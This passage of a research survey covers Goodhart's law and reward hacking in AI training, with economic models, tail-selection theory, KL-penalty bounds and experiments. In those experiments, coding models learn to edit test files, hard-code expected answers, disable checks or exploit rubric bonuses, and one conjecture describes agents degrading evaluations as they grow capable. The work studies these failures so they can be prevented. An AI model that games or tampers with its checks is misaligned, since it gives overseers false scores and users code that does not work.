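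*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the idea of hiding the weights to Jeremy Bentham, who in 1830 wanted candidates for the civil service not to know which part of a subject the examiners would test. In the classroom, a teacher could toss a coin after the work is done to decide which of the two marks counts. When cheating adds 3, a unit of it then earns 1.5 on average, against 2 for studying, just as under equal weights. When cheating adds 5, secrecy doesn't help, because a student who splits the effort evenly between the two kinds of cheating gains 2.5 on each mark, which is more than studying earns whichever mark counts.

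Ederer and colleagues study a harder case, in which workers know which of two tasks they find easier and the employer does not. With published linear pay formulas, the employer cannot get both types of worker to put effort into both tasks. Choosing at random between two formulas encourages risk-averse workers to insure themselves by balancing their effort, but the employer has to pay them for bearing the risk. A published formula is better when workers don't privately know which task they find easier, when they are not risk-averse enough, or when the employer gains too little from balanced effort.

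Building measures also takes resources. Wang and Huang argue that an AI agent with more tools has more qualities to evaluate, at least one for each tool and one for each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give 55 qualities and 20 tools give 210. They prove that the evaluated share falls towards zero if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, and conclude that reward hacking gets worse without limit. The conclusion relies on their assumption that each quality takes separate effort. If careful work produces most of the 210 qualities at once, evaluating a small share of them may still be enough to keep the agent working carefully.

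### When the size of the budget matters

Neither the budget *B* nor the curves *f*ᵢ appear in the definition of *κ*ⱼ, because honest and dishonest effort enter the same sum before the curve applies. When another mark becomes harder to gain by studying, it becomes harder to gain by cheating in the same proportion, so the rate at which one replaces the other never changes.

A student's effort budget can still affect which weights work. Suppose the homework mark equals its sum and the test mark is the square root of its sum. Each unit of effort again adds 3 to one sum if spent cheating, or 2 to both if spent studying. To keep a student with 50 units of effort studying, a test mark must count for 10 to 40 times as much as a homework mark. For a student with 200 units, the range is 20 to 80. A ratio of 15 therefore keeps the first student studying but leads the second to copy some homework.

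A common curve makes sense for homework, where a copied answer earns the same mark as a worked one, but it makes less sense for code. Once a programmer has fixed the easy bugs, each remaining one is harder to fix, whereas hard-coding the expected answer to another test takes about as long as hard-coding the first.

Suppose *x* units of honest work add 10√*x* to both a program's score and its correctness, while each unit of proxy-only work adds 1 to the score and takes 0.5 from correctness. Another unit of honest work adds about 5/√*x* to the score, which is more than 1 until *x* reaches 25. An agent that maximizes the score therefore puts its first 25 units into honest work, which raises correctness to 50, and the rest into proxy-only work. With a budget of 100 units, the score is 125 and correctness has dropped to 12.5, although honest work alone would have brought both to 100. With 125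 units, correctness is zero.

If the proxy-only activity does no harm, correctness stays at 50 however large the budget becomes. The extra effort adds nothing to the omitted good, but it does not undo what earlier effort produced.

The shortcut's yield determines where the turn comes. If each unit of the shortcut adds *c* to the score, honest work stops growing at 25/*c*² units and correctness peaks at 50/*c*. Halving *c* from 1 to 0.5 quadruples the honest work, to 100 units, and doubles the peak. So a shortcut that yields much less than the early honest work can still replace all the later work, and lowering its yield delays the turn without removing it.

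Shortcuts may also take effort to find. Suppose each unit of effort on honest work adds 1 to both score and correctness, while an exploit takes 20 units of effort to find, after which each further unit adds 3 to the score and nothing to correctness. With *B* units of effort in total, honest work yields a score of *B* and the exploit yields 3(*B* − 20), so the exploit scores higher when *B* is above 30. As *B* passes 30, maximizing the score moves all the effort from honest work to the exploit, and correctness drops from almost 30 to zero.

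In this example, score and correctness rise one for one at every budget under 30, so records from those budgets would show a perfect correlation and no sign of the break at 31. In the example with diminishing returns, correctness declines gradually, so an evaluator who checked it occasionally could see the trend.

An agent seldom knows beforehand whether an exploit exists. Suppose a search takes 20 units of effort and has an even chance of success, and that after a failed search the agent spends its remaining effort on honest work. Searching then raises the expected score only if the budget is above 40. If the chance of success is one in ten, the budget must be above 120. An agent that already knows the exploit, from its own earlier search or from another agent, doesn't need to search and will use the exploit at any budget, so cutting the budget back to 25 does not restore the honest work.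 Experiments are needed to determine how often AI systems in training find such exploits.

### What greater capability changes

Greater capability can reduce the effort honest work takes, make an exploit more productive, or make an exploit easier to find. Some of these changes favor honest work and others favor the exploit. The table shows what happens in the discovery example when an agent with 20 units of effort becomes twice as productive at one activity at a time, then at all of them.

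| What becomes twice as productive | Budget above which the agent uses the exploit | Correctness with 20 units |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 20 |
| Honest work | 60 | 40 |
| Using the exploit | 24 | 20 |
| Finding the exploit | 15 | 0 |
| All three | 15 | 0 |

An agent that gets better at programming writes more correct code, but one that gets better at searching for shortcuts switches to them and writes none. An agent that improves equally at everything also switches, because the search takes a fixed amount of work, which it can now finish in less time. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, uniform improvement makes no difference because it doesn't change how much of one kind of effort is needed to replace another. Whether more capable agents game the measure more or less therefore depends on which abilities grow fastest and whether shortcuts require a fixed amount of work, so any general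 claim needs evidence about both.

Wang and Huang conjecture a different kind of threshold, a critical capability *B*\* that separates two regimes. Below it, in what they call the Goodhart regime, the agent takes the evaluation as given and moves effort towards the qualities it covers. Above it, in the Campbell regime, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, the agent also spends effort *m* on making its output harder to assess. This reduces the number of qualities the evaluation covers from *K*₀ to *K*₀ − *h*(*m*).

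Wang and Huang's partial argument is that an agent with few resources gains so much from productive work that it has none to spare for degrading the evaluation. As resources grow, additional productive work brings less and less, until degrading the evaluation brings more, so at some point in between the two must be equal. They acknowledge that this isn't a proof, because they haven't shown that the net benefit of degrading the evaluation moves in only one direction as capability grows. If it rises and falls, agents could switch between honest work and manipulation several times as they become more capable. Wang and Huang also assume that evaluations cover no more, and perhaps less, as agents become more capable, an assumption they call plausible but not undeniable.

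The conjecture has another gap. In the objective used for the proved results, every evaluated quality adds a positive amount to the agent's payoff, so an agent that removed a quality from the evaluation would lose that amount and gain nothing in return. The conjecture therefore needs some other way for the agent to gain, such as an evaluator who gives full marks for whatever is too complicated to check. Some evaluators do this, but it does not follow from limited coverage.

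A second conjecture is that there may be a "capability trap", a range in which a more capable agent leaves its principal, the person it works for, worse off. Wang and Huang derive this from the first conjecture and compare it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and defects once it is strong. But the decline can happen without anyone tampering with the evaluation, if some activity raises only the proxy, does harm, and has returns that diminish more slowly than those of honest work. In the example with diminishing returns, correctness falls from 50 to 0 as the budget grows from 25 to 125, while the evaluation stays the same.

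### Pass marks

Many evaluations only decide who passes, so people stop raising their scores once they reach the mark. In a linear model by Ahmadi and colleagues, each feature takes its own amount of effort to raise, and features are compared by how much they add to the score per unit of effort. If a real improvement adds the most, the evaluator can use the true standard as the pass mark. If gaming adds the most, the evaluator can raise the mark by the most that anyone would find worthwhile to add by gaming. Exactly the qualified applicants then pass, but only by gaming. The measure is accurate again, but the omitted good does not increase because the unqualified have no reason to improve.

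Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, study the case in which responses do improve people. They find that, with a single feature, the pass mark with the fewest errors lies between the one that would be best if nobody reacted and the one that would be best if every reaction were gaming. They assume that someone who moves up to a given feature value has the same chance of a good outcome as those who were already there, and that higher values never lower that chance. These assumptions rule out harmful gaming, so the result helps to set the pass mark where the link between feature and outcome holds after people respond, but cannot establish that it holds.

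A rule can omit some qualities without reducing them. In *Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms*, Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues (2020) consider people who can change any of their features, with effort proportional to the distance they move, when the evaluator sees only some of the features. For a continuous score, the best linear rule keeps the true relative weights on the visible features and drops the rest. If three features matter equally and one is hidden, each unit of movement improves overall quality about 82% as much as it would if all three were visible. The hidden feature doesn't change, because nobody gains by changing it and nothing links it to the others. With a pass mark, the same weights can do badly because they may leave few people close enough to the mark to respond.

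How sharply people switch from honest work to gaming also depends on how costs rise with effort. Suppose an applicant needs 13 more points, and a unit of honest work adds 2 while a unit of gaming adds 3. If every unit costs the same, the applicant minimizes cost by only gaming. If the cost is the sum of the squares of the two efforts, so that each additional unit of either costs more than the last, the applicant minimizes it with 2 units of honest work and 3 of gaming. Efthymiou and colleagues find a sharp difference in behaviour between these two types of cost. A less costly way to raise only the proxy therefore need not eliminate the shared activity, even when the evaluator has only one score.

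### When effort carries over

Studying today also helps on tomorrow's test, but copying answers does not. *Stateful Strategic Regression* (Harris, Heidari and Wu, 2021) adds this effect to the classroom example and makes studying much weaker, so that a unit of effort adds only 1 to each mark when spent studying but 3 to one mark when spent cheating. In a single round, 1/3 + 1/3 is less than 1, so no weights on the marks make the student study. Suppose instead that there are three rounds, the marks are weighted equally, and knowledge lasts. Studying in the first round earns 1 point in each round, for a total of 3, while cheating earns 1.5 once. In the second round, studying earns 2 points and cheating 1.5. In the last round, studying earns only 1 point against 1.5 for cheating, so the student studies in the first two rounds and cheats in the third.

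Harris and colleagues prove that if the effects of one activity build up faster than those of the others, enough rounds will make that activity worthwhile at the start. They note that the same analysis applies when unwanted effort accumulates. An exploit that takes 20 units of effort to find and works from then on is also an investment, and a long horizon favours it for the same reason it favours studying.

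In *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026) calculate how much lasting skill favours honest improvement over gaming. People take a series of tests, with higher rewards at higher levels. A unit of honest improvement takes effort *c*⁺, and a unit of gaming takes a smaller effort *c*⁻. A share *γ* of a person's skill remains from one period to the next, and the person values a reward in the next period at *β* times the same reward now. Because lasting skill saves effort later, the effective effort of honest improvement is (1 − *βγ*)*c*⁺. If this is more than *c*⁻, no sequence of pass marks will make anyone improve honestly. With *β* = 0.9 and *γ* = 0.8, honest improvement that takes three times as much effort as gaming has an effective effort of 0.84 times that of gaming, so some sequence of pass marks may make people improve. If only half the skill lasts, the figure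 is 1.65 and no sequence will.

Even when the effort required favours improving over gaming, the height of the pass mark matters. With a single mark at a moderate height, people within reach of it improve and the rest do nothing. If the mark is higher, those close to it improve, those further away game, and those furthest away give up. If it is higher still, everyone who tries to pass does so by gaming. A very low mark can also fail when passing itself raises skill, for example through better teaching, because people then game to pass and rely on that boost to improve.

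These results assume that people plan ahead. In a related model with uncertain test results, *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) compares someone who never games with someone who never improves. A series of tests that become harder in small steps can give the person who never games a higher average payoff in the long run. But someone who can choose between gaming and improving, and who considers only the next test, still games every time because gaming is the easier way to pass it.

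## Theory: selecting the highest-scoring outputs

When a team keeps the highest-scoring of many programs written by a coding model, the result depends on how often the model produces honest programs and how often it produces shortcuts, and on how the score ranks them. The effort that each kind takes has no direct effect on the choice, because the model does not trade one off against the other.

### Error that is independent of value

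The simplest model treats the score as

*U* = *V* + *X*,

where *V* is the true value of an output and *X* is the error in its score. The two are independent, so knowing how good an output is gives no clue to how wrong its score is. Selection keeps only the outputs whose score exceeds a threshold *t*. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa explain that the average value of these outputs, as *t* rises, depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly larger and larger errors become rare.

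Suppose value and error both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. Extremes of either are then very rare, so a high score usually reflects some of each. A score of 6 is about 8,000 times as likely to combine a value of 3 with an error of 3 as to combine a value of 0 with an error of 6. Each extra point of score adds half a point of value on average, however high the threshold.

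If the chance of an error larger than *x* instead falls only as 1/*x*³, an error above 6 is an eighth as likely as an error above 3. A value above 3 is still hundreds of times rarer than a value above 0, so the highest scores come almost entirely from outputs with ordinary values and huge errors.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about what happens as selection becomes stricter. If the error in the score has a heavy tail and the tail of the value is sufficiently lighter, the average value of the selected outputs approaches the average of all outputs. If the tail of the error is lighter than any exponential curve and value has no upper bound, the average value of the selected outputs rises without limit. The paper calls the first case catastrophic, although on average it is no worse than picking an output at random.

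El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied goal values distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. With exponentially distributed error, selecting for higher scores raises the average goal value to a certain level, after which stricter selection has no further effect. With power-law error, which has a thicker tail, the average goal value rises and then falls back to where it began. The correlation between score and goal becomes negative among the top scores, because an output with a low goal value needs a larger error to pass the threshold, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the more the actual error tends to exceed it.

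They derive a rough rule from this for how selective one can safely be. If score and goal have an overall correlation of 0.99 and the error has a thick tail, keeping fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive. Safely keeping only the top 1% would take a correlation of about 0.99995. If the error is normal and the correlation is 0.99, their formula implies that the score stays informative down to roughly the top one in 50 billion. If the goal has a thicker tail than the error, the score becomes a better guide as selection gets stricter.

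### Exploits make the error depend on the value

The main objection to the tail results is that the error in a score may not be independent of the output's value. For example, a program that returns stored answers has low value because it does not solve the problem, and its high score has a large error for the same reason. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* also raises this objection, on the grounds that ambitious plans probably have larger effects and are harder to evaluate. Dependence can also help, since some very good work, such as a formal proof, is easy to check.

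Even a change that makes the score more accurate can spoil the result. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, value is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for outputs whose value lies between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. If every output had an error of that size, strong selection would give unlimited value. Here it never gets average value above 1, because only mediocre outputs can have large errors. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as zero, but it is 1, since selection still favours the best of the mediocre outputs.)

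When the error depends on the goal, a thinner tail is not always safer. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* analyses a case in which the worst outputs tend to have the largest errors, and the chance of an error above *x* falls as 1/*x*^(*b* − 1). As the selection threshold *t* rises, the gap between the average goal and its minimum shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*^(*b* − 1). Doubling the threshold divides this gap by 4 when *b* is 3 and by 16 when *b* is 5, so the goal falls faster when the tail is thinner. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which strong enough selection makes the expected goal infinitely bad. The error in that case averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but its tail is slightly thicker where the goal is lower.

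Their simulation of a recommender system shows how such an error can arise. A user's stated taste drifts towards whatever the system has already shown, and the designers' measure underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest score on the measure, 61,099, scores only 986 on the goal, while another version scores 56,539 on the goal. This is a toy model, but designers could plausibly misjudge how users will respond to a system in this way.

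Language models also provide indirect evidence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model on scores from a reward model fitted to human judgements. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. If the errors were also independent of value, strong optimization should keep improving the outputs, but earlier experiments had measured a decline in quality. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors depend on value.

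### Four Goodhart effects

Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "regressional Goodhart" for selecting error along with value. This happens whenever a score is inexact, even if no one does anything that raises only the score. If every program in a batch is an honest attempt, the highest-scoring one will have been lucky in which tests it faced, but it will usually be better than most of the others.

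Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches outputs unlike those on which people first observed the link between score and goal. A formula that fits ordinary cases may be too simple for extreme ones, or a different process may produce the extreme cases, as would happen if hard-coded programs filled all the top places. In joint-production terms, the shared activity produces the ordinary scores and a proxy-only activity produces the extreme ones.

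In causal Goodhart, the person using the metric intervenes in whatever produces it. This includes the teacher who changes grades, which is a proxy-only activity, and interventions on a shared cause, which may still produce more of both goods. Adversarial Goodhart involves someone else with different aims. One example is the story that British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Hunting was the shared activity because it yielded dead cobras and left fewer wild ones, while breeding was the proxy-only activity.

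The classification therefore does not separate coupling from decoupling, because a collapse in the correlation counts as a Goodhart effect even when people keep producing the omitted good. The four categories also do not indicate when a producer will switch to a proxy-only activity. That depends on the activity's cost when people choose their methods, and on its frequency when someone selects among finished outputs.

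### One exploit in 10,000

Suppose that one in 10,000 of a coding model's outputs is an exploit that outscores every legitimate output. If a team draws *n* outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one, the chance that it keeps an exploit is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. Let each legitimate output's score equal its value, let these values follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and let every exploit have a value of 0.

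| Outputs drawn | Chance that the winner is an exploit | Average value of the winner, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.54 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.48 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.93 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.42 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

Selecting the highest-scoring output raises value up to about 1,000 outputs, but the gains are lost as the number grows further. Ordinary checks would give little warning of this. If exploits score 10, the correlation between score and value across all outputs is 0.995. A reviewer who read 1,000 random outputs would have about a 90% chance of seeing no exploit. The error is bounded, so it has no heavy tail. Value still falls because the exploits are all equally poor.

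Suppose instead that an exploit adds 10 points to a program's score whatever the program's value, so that the error is independent of value. The average value of the winner still drops, to about 0.9 at 30,000 outputs, but then recovers to 2.5 at a million, because a batch that large contains many exploits and the highest-scoring one is also the most valuable of them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang saw a similar rise, fall and recovery in numerical calculations with log-normal error, though they have not proved it. The theorem about light tails holds here, but it guarantees unlimited value only in the limit, and a team drawing 30,000 outputs would be worse off than one drawing 10.

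If each program can only pass or fail, an exploit can't score higher than honest work that passes. Suppose 10% of outputs pass honestly, 0.01% pass through exploits, and the team picks at random among the passes. Exploits then make up about 0.1% of passes. Drawing more outputs makes it more likely that at least one passes, but doesn't change that share.

The protection weakens as tasks get harder, so the same model and tests can give reliable results on easy problems and worthless ones on hard problems. If honest passes are as rare as exploits, at one in 10,000, half of all passes are exploits. If the task is impossible, every pass is an exploit, which is why some tests of coding agents use impossible tasks. A team that keeps generating attempts at such a task until one passes will always end up with an exploit, while a team that stops after 10 attempts has only a 0.1% chance of getting one.

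### How training multiplies a rare exploit

Selection doesn't change the model, so the next batch contains exploits at the same rate. Suppose the team instead repeatedly retrains the model to imitate the programs that passed. If honest attempts pass 60% of the time and exploits always pass, each round multiplies the odds of an exploit by 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Exploits that start as one in 10,000 attempts make up about half of them after 18 rounds.

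Reinforcement learning does something similar in smaller steps. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, treat a language model as choosing among a few strategies for each problem. In one version of their model, which limits how far the policy moves at each step, the shares change by the rule

new share ∝ old share × *e*^(*η* × average reward),

where *η* is the step size. If honest attempts succeed 60% of the time and exploits always do, their average rewards differ by 0.4, so each step multiplies the odds of exploiting by *e*^(0.4*η*). Starting from 1.2%, exploits reach even odds after about 11/*η* steps. Starting from 0.01%, they take about 23/*η*. Making the exploit 120 times rarer at the start only doubles the delay.

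A team that picks the highest-scoring of 10 outputs gets an exploit about 11% of the time if 1.2% of the base policy's outputs are exploits, and 0.1% of the time if 0.01% are. Making exploits rarer in the base policy therefore gives much more protection to a team that selects outputs than to one that trains for a long time.

If the model never samples the exploit, the exploit's share stays at zero, because multiplying zero by anything gives zero. A short run may also miss a rare exploit by luck. If an exploit occurs at a rate of one in 10,000 attempts, 1,000 attempts have about a 90% chance of containing none. But the rule assumes a fixed list of strategies. In a real network, learning one behaviour also changes the probability of others, so an exploit absent at the start could appear later.

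The training method affects how fast a rare strategy spreads. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) rewards each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, a rare strategy spreads much more slowly under plain GRPO because its growth depends on the square of its share. A strategy that starts at 0.01% therefore takes about 110 times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 1.2%.

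In their model, the direction of training depends on the rate at which good solutions pass minus the rate at which bad ones do. If this difference is positive, training drives out the bad solutions, and noise in the checking only slows the process. If it is negative, bad solutions take over. They confirmed that the direction reverses at zero by adding artificial errors to the rewards of a small model learning to write Python. In the example above, where honest attempts are the good solutions and exploits are the bad ones, the difference is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4.

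That example holds the honest success rate at 60%, and the result depends heavily on this rate. If it rises to 90%, the difference in reward shrinks to 0.1, and an exploit that starts at 0.01% needs about 92/*η* steps to reach even odds. If training can reinforce correct solutions directly, they receive the same reward as exploits, and the odds between the two stay fixed. An exploit that starts at 1.2% of attempts then ends at about 2%, which is its initial share of passing attempts. Exploits take over when the model cannot learn to do the task reliably, or learns it too slowly.

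### Staying close to the base policy

If a proxy goes wrong mainly on outputs that the base policy rarely produces, one remedy is to keep the trained policy close to the base policy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds its definitions on this idea. A proxy is *r*-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is *r* > 0 across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

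One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. Average speed is the proxy, and total commuting time is what matters. Under ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. A policy that maximizes average speed learns to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation under ordinary driving didn't reflect its effect on commuting time.

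The definition is more lenient towards proxies than the one by Skalse and colleagues, under which almost every proxy is hackable. Whether a model counts as hacking its reward also depends on its base policy. A coding model that starts with 10% of its programs correct and ends with 30% correct and 70% exploits has not hacked its reward in this sense, because it has improved on its base policy.

To measure distance from the base policy, Laidlaw and colleagues use the chi-squared divergence. If the base policy produces output *i* with frequency *qᵢ* and the new policy with frequency *pᵢ*,

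*χ*² = Σ *pᵢ*²/*qᵢ* − 1.

They prove that, for any policy that does only things the base policy sometimes does,

gain in true reward ≥ (1/*r*) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − *r*²)*χ*²)),

with both gains in standard deviations under the base policy.

Suppose that half of the base policy's programs pass their tests, that passing has a correlation of 0.8 with true value, and that training produces a policy whose programs always pass. This raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If the new policy produces the same mix of passing programs as before, *χ*² is 1 and true value is guaranteed to rise by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If it always uses an exploit that made up one in 10,000 of the base policy's outputs, *χ*² is 9,999 and the lower bound is about −74, which is too low to be useful. The proxy score is the same in both cases, and the bounds differ only because the second policy is much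 further from the base policy.

The usual penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback uses a different measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows less than the chi-squared divergence when rare outputs become common. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward has a heavy tail, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence close to zero. For example, suppose an output appears once in a million times and scores a million points above the rest. Producing it 0.1% of the time raises the average score by about 1,000 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.006 and a chi-squared divergence of about 1. Kwa and colleagues prove only that such policies exist, and they think ordinary training would usually produce other policies.

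The penalty's effect also depends on whether it compares single actions or the situations they lead to. In a simulation of diabetes care, the proxy counts the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often each policy reaches each situation. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two comparisons are equivalent.

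Keeping the policy close to the base policy limits improvements as well as exploits. The penalty on an output depends on how rare it was under the base policy, so an ingenious correct algorithm that the model produced once in 10,000 attempts gets the same penalty as an equally rare trick. In a pandemic simulation whose proxy omits political costs, the base policy has a true reward of −12.26, and optimizing the proxy without a penalty lowers it to −29.57. With the various penalties, the true reward is between −12.29 and −10.24, while training on the true reward gives −2.65. The penalties prevented the collapse, but even the best one achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement. In the traffic simulation, the best penalty achieved over four fifths of the possible improvement.

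Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy against the worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation. If *g* is the gain in the proxy in standard deviations, they guarantee a gain in true reward of at least

*rg* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(*χ*² − *g*²).

For the policy that keeps the same mix of passing programs, this comes to 0.8 standard deviations, exactly what that policy gains, instead of 0.5. In tests on traffic, pandemic, glucose and language-model tasks, their method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. Part of the difference came from estimating the distance more carefully. Laidlaw and colleagues had trained their estimator too little, and their policies still visited some situations that the base policy never reached.

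Liu and colleagues also tried a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It did well when the list of features was right, but worse when the true reward included features not on the list. An omitted good is often one of these missing features, so this version is weakest where the problem is most likely to arise.

Both methods need a value for *r*, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it. For each task, they tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. Laidlaw and colleagues picked their settings by looking at the true reward, which a developer with only a proxy cannot do. People could estimate *r* by judging a sample of the base policy's outputs, but a sample of ordinary size would probably contain none of the rare exploits.

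## Training experiments that score both the proxy and the real goal

In an ordinary training run, the developer sees only the proxy, so a rising score could mean better work or better exploits. Some researchers therefore build tasks where they can compute both the proxy and the true reward, a score for what they actually want. They train a model on the proxy alone and record the true reward as they go. Any change in the true reward is then an effect of optimizing the proxy, and the researchers can repeat the run with one thing changed. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), for instance, uses a leaky evaluator to reward coding models and a strict one to audit them.

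Few tasks are suitable for these experiments. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary mathematics problems leave little to exploit, because matching the right answer is nearly the whole goal. The large coding environments AI companies use for training do have loopholes, but judging the true result there is expensive and partly subjective.

### A number puzzle with editable tests

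Khalifa and colleagues use a puzzle in which the model must reach a target by combining given numbers, each used once. For example, it can reach 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10 by computing 83 − 96/6 − 10. The model receives one file for its answer and another containing the code that checks it, and it may return edited versions of both. The proxy is 1 if the returned check passes, and the true reward is 1 if the answer solves the original puzzle. Solving the puzzle is the shared activity because it earns both, and tampering with the files is the proxy-only activity.

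They first trained eight openly available models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on the proxy. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to tamper, and their true reward stopped rising when they did. The other six got better at solving puzzles. The same loophole was available to all eight throughout training and would have earned them the same reward.

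Results were very different when the model was first fine-tuned to imitate solutions written by a stronger one, as developers often do before reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and, following usual practice, kept the 15,599 that passed the check. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed by tampering. Nobody had asked o4-mini to tamper, but it sometimes did when it could not find an answer.

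The fine-tuned models still almost never tampered at the start of reinforcement learning. But during training, exploit rates peaked at 80 to 90% for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, neither of which had learned to exploit the test when trained directly. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B exploited the test on 96% of puzzles when it gave its most likely answer and on 85% when it sampled more freely. Both models' true reward fell as exploits spread, so exploits were replacing correct solutions that the models had been able to find.

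Llama-3.1-8B's exploit rate stayed near zero throughout, and the rates for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. To test whether the smaller models had seen too few exploits, the researchers built fine-tuning sets of exactly 2,000 solutions, of which 5, 10 or 20% were exploits, and fine-tuned three 3-billion-parameter models on them. Llama-3.2-3B ended at about 80% exploits with every mix, and a higher share of exploits in the set only made the rise happen earlier. With the 5% mix, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%. With the 10% and 20% mixes, they reached 45 to 52%.

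The 5% set held 100 exploits, about half as many as the original set, yet it had a much stronger effect on Llama-3.2-3B. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that small models respond to the concentration of exploits rather than their number. The shortage of honest solutions may also explain the result. The small set contained 1,900 of them, compared with about 15,400 in the original, and a model with less honest practice has more to gain from tampering. A result from Qwen2.5-3B weakly supports this explanation. Trained directly, with no examples of either kind, it ended at about 60% exploits, three times the rate it reached after fine-tuning on a set that was 95% honest.

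The exploiting also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises, a monitoring model classified 3% of Qwen2.5-7B's passing solutions as exploits before this training and 38% afterwards. On harder exercises the figure was 14%. The technique also changed, from altering the checks to storing the answers that the visible tests expected.

### Discovery and pressure

To isolate the effect of those few exploits, the researchers deleted them from the original fine-tuning set and gave Qwen2.5-7B the same reinforcement learning as before. Exploits stayed near zero throughout, and the model came to solve about 78% of puzzles, the best result of any condition. The proxy, the loophole and the amount of training were the same as in the run that ended at 96% exploits, but in that run the model already had some tendency to tamper when reinforcement learning began.

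*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the same distinction in general terms, between behaviour that a method could produce and behaviour that a particular optimizer finds. In the puzzle experiments, each direct run involved at least 120,000 attempts, so an exploit that a model tried once in 10,000 attempts would have turned up about a dozen times. Either the six honest models tried tampering less often than that, or a handful of successes was too few for training to reinforce it.

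Optimization pressure was also necessary, since the fine-tuned models hardly ever tampered before reinforcement learning began. The two together were not enough for Llama-3.1-8B. Khalifa and colleagues suspect that its earlier training explains why, but they have not tested this.

The examples also influenced which exploit a model adopted. Qwen2.5-7B, whose fine-tuning set included examples of tampering, disabled the check. Qwen2.5-3B, which found an exploit on its own, changed the puzzle into one it could solve.

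Six of the eight models improved at the real task when trained on an easily exploited measure. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest claim in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), that reward hacking is the "inevitable consequence" of optimizing against a simplified measure. A defender of the claim could reply that the runs were short, and that the models would have found the loophole with longer training.

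In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) study how long a model takes to discover an exploit. They had a language model score answers against a list of criteria, and added a bonus whenever an answer had some irrelevant feature, such as particular words, a fixed layout, a blessing or praise of itself. They trained Qwen3-4B on the total and tracked the judge's score without the bonus. They tested four features on each of two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. In six of the eight combinations, the model began exploiting the bonus between steps 68 and 478. In the other two it never did, probably because it rarely produced the feature by chance.

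For the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, they also measured how often the feature appeared in good answers. The odds ratio in the table is the odds of the feature in successful answers divided by its odds in unsuccessful ones, so a ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers.

| Task | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|
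| Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | 1.02 | 68 |
| Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |

Features that accompanied good answers came to dominate sooner. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that when training reinforces good answers, it also reinforces whatever comes with them. If they are right, the same activity that produces good answers can make a rare exploit common, and features that look harmless because they accompany quality deserve the most scrutiny. The pattern is fairly regular, but six runs of one small model are weak evidence for a general rule.

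The damage also varied. On a health benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without any bonus. With a bonus for certain words it scored 44.4, still above its starting score, but with a bonus for self-praise it fell to 36.1. On the instruction task, every model that exploited a bonus did worse than before training.

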